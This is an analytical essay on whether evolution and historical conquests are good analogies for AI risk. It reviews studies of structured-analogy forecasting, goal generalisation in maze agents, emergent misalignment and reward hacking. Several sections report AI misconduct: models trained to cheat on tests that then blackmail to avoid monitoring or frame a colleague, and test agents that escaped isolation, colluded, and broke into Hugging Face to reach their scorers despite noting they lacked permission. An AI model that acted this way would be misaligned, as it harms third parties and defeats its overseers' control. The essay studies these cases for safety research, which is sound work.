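Green and Armstrong tested whether analogies work better when experts use them systematically. They took eight real conflicts, disguised most of them, and asked experts to choose what happened from a list of three to six possible outcomes. In one conflict, artists occupied a gallery to demand money from the government. In another, a country threatened to bomb its neighbour's new dam.

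Some experts only made a forecast. Others first described as many similar cases as they could. They listed how each case resembled the conflict and differed from it, rated its similarity from 0 to 10, and matched its result to one of the conflict's possible outcomes. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome matched to the highest-rated case as the forecast, regardless of the expert's own prediction.

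| Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% |
| Experts without a method | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies from experts who listed only one case | 38% |
| Structured analogies from experts who listed two or more | 56% |
| Two or more cases, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The method did better in seven of the eight conflicts. In 22 forecasts, experts went against their own analogies and were right 25% of the time. Following the rule would have made them right 45% of the time. More years in conflict management didn't help, and neither did discussing the problem with colleagues.

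The results are less reliable than they look. The 60% comes from only 23 forecasts. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random, and fewer people replied to the longer questionnaire, so those who did may have been more careful. They also moved 44 forecasts by experts who couldn't think of any analogy into the group without a method. If those forecasts had stayed with the group asked to use analogies, its accuracy would have been roughly 42%, which is still better than unaided judgement, but by a smaller margin.

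Green and Armstrong also tried combining all 210 analogies in four different ways, and got only 39% or 40% right. Following each expert's closest case worked better, which counts somewhat against Barnett's proposal. A list of every analogy may therefore be most useful for finding the closest one. But these experts wrote down whatever came to mind rather than searching exhaustively, as Barnett proposes.

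Later studies found smaller gains from structured analogies alone and larger gains from discussion. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014) asked 55 experts to forecast the results of two government schemes. One subsidized laptops for students, and the other taught parents about internet safety. A simpler version of structured analogies, in which experts made the final forecast themselves, improved accuracy by 8.4% over unaided judgement. The Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous forecasts after seeing a summary of the group's answers, improved accuracy by 27%. Meeting to discuss analogies improved it by 54.4%, but only one group of five people did this.

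*Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects* (Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami) found a similar ranking using a disguised space mission. Analogies beat unaided judgement, and pooling them in groups worked better still. *Superforecasting reality check* (Katsagounos, Thomakos and colleagues, 2020) reports that training in structured analogies improved forecasts. Konstantinos Nikolopoulos worked on all three studies, so they are not fully independent.

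### What a structured exercise on AI would need

The experiments concerned strikes, takeovers and public projects, which have happened many times before. To use the method on AI, someone would first have to write a short description of the situation and a list of possible outcomes specific enough to match against past cases. One outcome might be that AI systems permanently control most of the world's energy supply against the wishes of its governments. Green and Armstrong recommend consulting unbiased experts or experts with opposing biases. Barnett and Soares, for example, could each check that the description was fair.

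The people supplying the analogies should know many past cases firsthand. Ecologists, military historians and people who have worked under a military government would probably be more useful than AI researchers, who may know AI best but have fewer cases to compare it to. The organizers should also choose the rule for turning analogies into a forecast before they see any answers.

Disguising the target, as Green and Armstrong did, would help keep the experts' opinions of AI from affecting which cases they remembered. The description could refer to a new group that works much faster than its hosts, can copy its members and depends on its hosts for energy. But it would also have to specify whether the group wants power, and people disagree about whether AI will. The organizers could give half the experts a version in which the group wants power and half a version in which nobody knows whether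 it does, then see how much the forecasts differ.

Even then, nobody could score the main forecast for years, if ever. The organizers could include smaller questions about AI that can be answered within a year or two, such as whether companies will let AI agents control company bank accounts without human approval. Accurate forecasts on those questions would be some reason to trust the method on AI, but they would not show that it works for an event unlike any the experts have seen.

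## Does direct evidence from AI systems make the analogies unnecessary?

When Yudkowsky wrote about sugar, fat and reproduction in 2007, no AI system was capable enough to show what goals training would give it. Researchers can now train such systems, vary the training and observe the results. If they can learn what they need from these experiments, precedents from evolution and history may add nothing.

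### A war already under way

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes this case with an example about wars. Most wars have fewer than one million casualties, so that is a reasonable starting point for forecasting the next war. But it would be absurd to conclude from this that the war between Russia and Ukraine has had fewer than a million. Estimates for that war are uncertain, but almost any evidence from the war itself outweighs an average of all the others. The post accepts that a comparison with evolution might have been a reasonable part of someone's best guess about AI in 2005. It argues that we now have much more direct evidence of how trained systems behave in new situations, and that even poor evidence of this kind is better than the comparison.

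The general idea is called screening off. Direct evidence D screens off a precedent E from a hypothesis H if

P(H | D and E) = P(H | D).

Someone who knows D then learns nothing more about H from E. For example, dark clouds are a sign that the street outside is wet, but once you have looked at the street, the clouds add no information about whether it is wet.

The commenter on the post who prefers the comparison with learning in one person's lifetime still ranks it below experiments on language models themselves.

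### Goals in a maze

Hubinger and colleagues only imagined their mazes with red doors, but Brown and Young (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simple agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, then trained most of them again with a different object. They tested each of the 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in a maze and recording which one the agent reached first in each of 100 attempts per pair.

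The agents' preferences were fairly consistent, even though for most pairs nothing in training had settled which object they should prefer. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even when they had nothing to do with the new goal.

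This supports Hubinger and colleagues' claim that training can fail to fully determine a system's goal, and that the system may still pursue something consistently. The agents' early preferences also persisted, somewhat as people kept their ancestral tastes after their surroundings changed. The resemblance is loose, because Brown and Young deliberately retrained their agents, whereas natural selection has had little time to change modern humans' tastes.

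The experiment also gives some reason for optimism. Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history, even for kinds of training not used to build it. If developers could do the same for large AI systems, they could find an unintended goal before release. But these agents were small networks in eight-by-eight mazes, and nobody knows whether the method would work on anything much larger.

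### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In language models, bad behaviour can spread far beyond the training examples. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) follows up an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, for instance by praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar test, in which training on risky financial data raised Llama-3.3-70B's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%.

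A company's training data would probably contain only a few bad examples among many good ones, so Dubiński and colleagues mixed the flawed code with ordinary helpful answers. When 20% of the examples were flawed code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the standard test questions were misaligned. But when they asked for answers in a format that resembled the code examples, 22.3% were misaligned. They also trained the model on recipes, a fifth of which were for fish and contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

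Researchers disagree about why this happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of explanation. The bad examples may strengthen something like a malicious character already in the model, the model may respond to the intentions that the examples imply, or the cause may lie in the training process itself. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's internal activity on the test questions, measured before the narrow training, could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This suggests that the result depends heavily on what the model has already learned.

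If the explanation about a malicious character is right, these experiments point to a different mechanism from the one the evolutionary analogy suggested. In the analogy, a mind pursues a proxy that used to serve what selection favoured. A language model has instead been trained on a lot of text about how malicious people talk and behave, and a few thousand bad examples may be enough to make it act like them. Natural selection did not start with a mind that had already learned such behaviour. Emergent misalignment is therefore a reason to worry about AI, but it does little to show that human evolution is a good guide to AI.

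The size of the effect is also uncertain. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the lengths matched, the models could switch back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Domingues and colleagues add that the measured rates depend on the questions researchers ask, the AI model that judges the answers and the threshold for counting an answer as bad.

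### Learning to cheat

Developers wouldn't release a model trained to write insecure code, but they can reward cheating by accident. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system scores well without doing the task. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the model was rewarded for tricking the tests rather than for writing correct programs. They then tested the trained models in other situations, including one where a model could blackmail someone to avoid being monitored and one where it could frame a human colleague for breaking the law. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse in these situations, while models that never learned to cheat did not.

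Changing the wording of the training instructions prevented most of the harm. When the instructions described cheating as acceptable in this case, the models still cheated, but elsewhere they behaved about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny note that another team found no measurable benefit from this technique in the models it tested. Dubiński and colleagues found that it can leave bad behaviour that appears only in response to certain cues.

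Jose and Stastny also tried to do the same thing in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to describe cheating favourably, even when they argued with it. But after it learned to cheat, its overall misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that learned to cheat without first being trained on the documents. A model's statements about its values can therefore be a poor guide to how later training will change it.

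These results confirm the general worry that rewarding one thing can produce other, unwanted dispositions. But the same kind of cheating had different effects depending on how the instructions described it. Evolution has no equivalent, because an explanation of why sweet food is rewarded can't change how selection shapes a genome. Someone who relied on the evolutionary precedent would therefore have had no reason to look for a remedy in the wording of the instructions.

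### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, examined why in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Ajeya Cotra was one of the investigators. Two years earlier, Barnett had criticized Cotra's comparison of AI to a baby chimpanzee.

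OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators used AI to classify the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
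|---|---|
| Information about the program that would score their work, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scoring program so they could pass tasks they couldn't complete honestly. The agents often wrote that the attack went beyond what they had permission to do, but this rarely limited their actions. They tried to get past automated checks much more often than they seemed to want to deceive people.

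The incident supports instrumental convergence better than it supports the comparison with evolution. Many of the agents took login details and infrastructure because these might be useful for an ordinary aim, and nobody had given them a desire for power. The incident still falls far short of showing what Thorstad asks for, that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

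Unlike people, who mostly ignore their genetic fitness, these agents cared a great deal about their scores but ignored what the scores were supposed to measure. That looks more like a problem with the scoring rule than inner misalignment. However, some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for others, which is hard to explain if each wanted only a high score. One researcher told METR that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain situations during training. If that was the cause, a habit that was useful in training carried over to a setting where it did harm, much as the human taste for sugar did. METR did not investigate this possibility.

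The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. Nobody has yet answered that question for this incident, so we know more about the agents' goals than about how they acquired them. Even the figures on motives are provisional, because the investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. The AI model that helped them with the analysis had also taken part in the attack.

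### Can developers train the bad behaviour away?

The results so far come from researchers looking for bad behaviour or investigating it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried to remove it. They gave AI agents up to 48 hours to find training methods that would reduce one of ten problems, including deception, power-seeking and reward hacking. The agents could see how their methods scored on several tests, but Chen and colleagues kept one test hidden.

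On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The improvements also held on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had worked on. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas. The best AI method did better on all seven problems the researchers had proposed ideas for, but they could not revise their ideas, while the AI agents could try about 150 methods.

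This supports Pope's objection that developers can correct mistakes that evolution could not. It also counts against a simple reading of the human case, which implies that unintended goals would be very hard to remove.

But Chen and colleagues chose problems that already had good tests, most of the experiments used small models, and the problems were reduced, not necessarily eliminated. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that on tasks that are hard to check, automated research could look convincing but contain mistakes that neither people nor AI notice. The work of Dubiński and colleagues shows how this might happen, since a model that passes the standard tests can still misbehave when a question resembles its bad training examples. Chen and colleagues also caught and excluded cheating by the AI systems doing the research in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs they monitored.

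### Today's AI is also a source

The AI systems people fear most don't exist yet, so predicting their risks from current systems is more like forecasting the total casualties of a war that began last week than estimating casualties in the war in Ukraine. Last week's casualties are better evidence than the average of all wars, but a forecaster would also need to know how wars tend to grow, and would have to learn that from other wars.

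Predicting how a far more capable AI will behave from how today's models behave is therefore also an argument from a source to a target. It needs its own linking assumption, that whatever shapes the behaviour of today's models will keep working the same way as models become more capable. Crowther and colleagues objected that physicists can't learn about black holes without looking at one. Their objection applies here too, because no experiment on a weaker system tests the more capable one.

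Direct evidence from one generation of AI can be a poor guide to a later one. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* describes how its author expected in 2015 that any intelligent AI would obviously have goals, as intelligent animals do. The author dropped this view when chatbots could hold intelligent conversations without showing much sign of having goals. The agents in the Hugging Face incident then pursued a goal for days, so on this point the analogy with animals was a better guide than the chatbots had been.

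Extrapolation can fail even within a single model. When Dubiński and colleagues changed only the format of the answers, the share of bad answers rose from almost zero to more than a fifth. Going from a system that people can easily switch off to one they can't is a much greater change. If an AI behaves well only because people can switch it off, as in leogao's example, no test run under human control is guaranteed to reveal that.

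Both inferences need a linking assumption, but that doesn't make them equally weak. The table compares how much each source shares with the advanced AI that people worry about.

| Feature of advanced AI | Human evolution | Today's AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training adjusts the mind directly | No, selection changes genomes | Yes |
| It learns from human writing | No | Yes |
| Developers choose the rewards and can correct mistakes | No | Yes |
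| It can remake the world it lives in | Yes | Only in small ways so far |
| It can stop others from correcting it | Nobody was trying to correct humans | Not for long |

Today's AI systems share far more of the mechanism that forms goals with future AI than human evolution does, so they are a much better guide to which goals future AI will acquire. Researchers can also partly test the link between weaker and stronger AI by predicting a larger model's behavior from a smaller one and then checking the prediction, as Chen and colleagues did with models up to 4.7 times larger. Nobody can do this for the link between human evolution and AI. These tests are limited, however, because the ability that matters is successfully resisting correction, and the first AI that could do so would differ in that respect from every system tested before it.

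The human precedents keep some value on questions where today's AI systems provide little evidence. Humans are the only known minds that have moved far beyond the conditions that shaped them and remade their surroundings. Experiments on AI systems' goals provide almost no evidence about whether a more capable group could overpower a less capable one. But the lack of other evidence doesn't make the human precedents reliable, and the objections to them are as strong as before.

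The earlier numerical example shows how much the analogies might still add. X was the hypothesis that a general mechanism gives minds unintended goals, and H was the hypothesis that advanced AI will have dangerous ones. Suppose experiments find unintended goals in today's systems, and that this result had a probability of 0.9 if X is true. If X is false, the probability was still 0.3, because the cause might be some flaw in current methods that developers will fix. The result raises the probability of X from 0.5 to 0.75, and the probability of H from 0.40 to 0.50. If the human case has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 for X, adding it raises the probability of H to about 0.53.

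On these invented numbers, the experiments outweigh the precedent, but the precedent still adds a little evidence. The more firmly experiments settle whether X is true, the less the precedent can add. If developers abandoned today's training methods for very different ones, the experiments would become less relevant, and people would have more reason to look at other minds again. But those minds would be a good guide only if the new methods resembled the processes that shaped those minds.

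## If an analogy is not evidence, what is it good for?

Barnett accuses people of choosing AI analogies for the image they evoke, but he doesn't want to ban analogies. In his view, an analogy can explain an unfamiliar concept, evoke an image, or serve as one example from a reference class. He thinks explanations and images are generally bad arguments, and that a single example is a weak one until someone has searched for the others in its class.

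People use the precedents from evolution and history in all three ways. Soares uses apes and condoms to explain how a mind's goals could differ from what the process that shaped it favoured. A reader can understand this idea without believing that AI will turn out the same way. The comparison with gorillas is mostly an illustration. The conquests Kokotajlo describes could belong to a reference class of attempts by small forces to take over large societies, but he chose only successful ones.

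### What a single case can prove

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts human evolution as a counterexample to the claim that selected minds always pursue what they were selected for. A counterexample disproves a universal claim without showing that exceptions are likely. If one person survives a fall from an aeroplane without a parachute, it is false that nobody can survive such a fall, but jumping would still be a bad idea. According to the post, nobody can draw a much stronger conclusion from evolution.

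How much a counterexample weakens a sceptic's position depends on the sceptic's reasons. Some sceptics may expect an AI to want whatever its developers reward because they think selection always produces minds that want what it selects for. The human case shows that this is false. But it doesn't affect the position of a sceptic who expects the same thing because developers can inspect an AI and correct it, since nobody inspected or corrected our ancestors as they evolved.

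| Sceptical claim | Does a precedent refute it? |
|---|---|
| Selecting minds for one result always produces minds that want that result | Yes. Selection favoured fitness, and people mostly want other things |
| A mind that understands what shaped it will adopt that aim | Yes. People learn about natural selection and go on using contraception |
| A group has to be stronger than everyone else combined before it can take over | Yes. Cortés won with the help of allies |
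| An AI without evolved drives has no reason to seek power | No. All the humans in the precedents had evolved drives |
| Developers will find and correct dangerous goals in time | No. Evolution had no developers |

To judge how useful the counterexamples are, we need to know what sceptics argue. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used three language models to analyse what guests said about AI in long interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast between 2018 and 2026. The models divided each opinion into a conclusion and its premises, including unstated ones, and grouped the arguments that relied on the same causal story. The paper reports 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk and 106 pessimistic ones.

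Ten guests made the most common optimistic argument, that AI progress is narrow and gradual, with no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. No precedent from evolution or the conquests can refute this. Five guests argued that because people design AI, it lacks evolved drives such as self-preservation and so will have no motive to threaten people. Humans can't be a counterexample to that argument either.

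Counterexamples are more useful against two rarer arguments. One guest argued that a superintelligent AI would have no reason to fight people, because beings with vastly different abilities don't have conflicting interests. But people are vastly more capable than locusts and still compete with them for crops. Four guests argued that genuine intelligence rules out single-minded, catastrophic goals, partly because an AI able to destroy the world could also reason about human values. But people can reason about genetic fitness without caring about it. These four guests could answer that ethics differs from fitness here, or that they meant only that such an AI is unlikely.

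These counts are probably a fair but imperfect guide to what the guests said. Two reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked the arguments against summaries that the models had also written, not against the interviews.

### Suggesting what to test

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a letter Charles Darwin wrote in May 1860 as an example of using an analogy to persuade people to take an idea seriously. In the letter, Darwin defended his right to propose natural selection as a hypothesis. Breeders had changed domestic animals by choosing which ones reproduced. Darwin thought this, together with what people knew about variation and the struggle for existence, made natural selection probable in "some very slight degree". He could then ask whether it explained a large number of other facts. Some scholars read Darwin's reasoning differently.

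Biologists now accept natural selection because of fossils, genes and changes they have observed in living populations, and they would still accept it without the analogy to pigeon breeding.

The gap between human desires and fitness led to a testable question about AI. If several goals would earn a system the same reward in training, which one will it pursue in a new situation? Hubinger and colleagues compared AI training with evolution when they analysed this problem, and Brown and Young later tested a version of it with agents in mazes. Researchers might have thought of the question without the analogy, and the maze results would be just as good.

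An analogy can also guide researchers for too long. Physicists relied on a comparison between atoms and tuning forks for many years before quantum theory provided a completely different explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns of a worse outcome, in which a misleading analogy becomes entrenched because researchers produce data that fit it. For example, researchers who expected AI to behave like an evolved animal might test only for animal-like drives. They could then miss emergent misalignment, the spread of bad behaviour from narrow training, which has no close parallel in evolution.

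### Real and illusory understanding

Some people defend the comparison with evolution as a good way to communicate about AI, even if it is poor evidence. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* rejects this defence. It argues that a comparison accurate enough to teach people how AI will behave would also be accurate enough to support strong conclusions. Since this one isn't, the post says, people come away with the false impression that they understand AI. The post also accuses advocates of presenting the comparison as an accurate way to think about training, without warning listeners that it is a simplification, and then treating it as just a metaphor when someone points out the inaccuracies.

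The post compares this to teaching rocket physics. A beginner who hears that objects don't move in space as they do in air may ask what their motion is like. The post answers that it is like nothing in daily life, and the beginner must learn it as it is. A footnote more helpfully suggests spending fifty hours playing Kerbal Space Program, a game about building and flying rockets.

One of Barnett's readers replied to this kind of criticism that few people are strong abstract thinkers, so most need something concrete. That is probably true, but a concrete example doesn't have to be an analogy. The maze with red doors takes a minute to explain, and it is a simple case of AI training rather than an analogy for it. But an agent lost in a maze doesn't convey why anyone would worry about extinction.

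The comparison with evolution can help someone really understand one idea without proving it or teaching them how AI training works. The idea, which a commenter on the post explains without mentioning evolution, is that knowing a system scores well in training doesn't tell us how it gets its score, so we can't be confident how it will behave in new conditions. Listeners have understood this if they can apply it to the maze, but not if they conclude that AI systems will have cravings like ours.

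Evolutionary language can also mislead people about who is responsible for AI. In *Darwin in the machine*, Nugen (2025) examines how biological wording in AI research encourages people to imagine AI systems as separate, autonomous beings. Some writers go further and describe AI as a new species under the same evolutionary pressures as living things. People who picture AI this way may forget that companies decide which systems to build and release.

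*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, warns that scepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic, but undue alarmism could also lead to bad outcomes and missed opportunities.

### When each side has its own analogy

One of Barnett's readers proposed pairing each analogy with a plausible rival, and two of the podcast interviews show what might happen if people did. LeCun compared AI to turbojets. Engineers started with no general principle of safety, but they refined their designs over decades, and better turbojets are safer. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligent AI to a perpetual motion machine, which is physically impossible.

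Someone who hears both comparisons is less likely to mistake either for a description of AI, but still has to decide which is closer. Koçak and colleagues trace the clash between the two analogies to a more basic disagreement about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. If LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed about that, they would have little reason to argue about the turbojet analogy. So opposed analogies can help people find the underlying question quickly, but people need evidence from elsewhere to answer it.

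Both sides appeal to evolution. Optimists on the podcast used it to explain why AI would lack dangerous drives, while one pessimist argued that competition would select for aggressive or self-copying AI. The two sides could agree on all the biology and still disagree about how AI would behave.

Disagreements about existential risk from AI seem to be more about causes and forecasts than about facts. In an average pair of opposed arguments, 40% of the basic disagreements concerned causes, 26% concerned forecasts and only 19% concerned facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises. These figures cover all kinds of argument, not just analogies, but they suggest that teaching people more about gorillas or conquistadors would do little to settle the debate.

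### Do analogies change people's minds?

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of the American public. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was, and gave a new estimate. In the main round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by only about 1.3%.

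One of the arguments was the second species argument, which *ten arguments that ai is an existential risk* illustrates with a picture of an orangutan using a stick as a tool, captioned with the question of whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. This argument was in the second-best group for raising estimates, alongside one about competent AI agents whose goals don't match ours. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did better, and an argument from expert opinion did worst. The comparison with animals therefore had no obvious advantage over a more abstract argument for a similar conclusion.

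The poll was too noisy to support fine distinctions. As a control, AI Impacts included an "argument" claiming only that AI might contribute substantially to making music. People rated it the third most compelling of the eleven, although it was the third worst at raising their estimates.

Counterarguments had a much larger effect. In the first, smaller round, each argument came with a list of counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only 7 raised them. One objection to the argument about competent AI agents, for instance, is that it seems to apply equally to corporations, so its supporters need to explain why corporations are not an existential risk. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. This suggests that presenting counterarguments can keep a single argument from swaying people, but not that it makes their estimates more accurate.

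People may respond more to a longer presentation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of a Harvard audience taken before and after an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and Kestin then led a 35-minute conversation, raising counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimated chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

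Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. We would expect this difference if the experts had already taken the arguments into account. But people chose to attend, one of the researchers was the main speaker, and we can't use the survey to separate the effect of analogies from that of everything else people heard.

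The same newcomers' confidence in their estimates also rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sign of greater clarity. Critics of analogies would also predict the increase, because people who wrongly think they understand something feel confident too. A test of understanding could help separate these explanations. For example, the researchers could describe the maze with red doors and ask why a perfect score in training doesn't show which goal the agent has learned.
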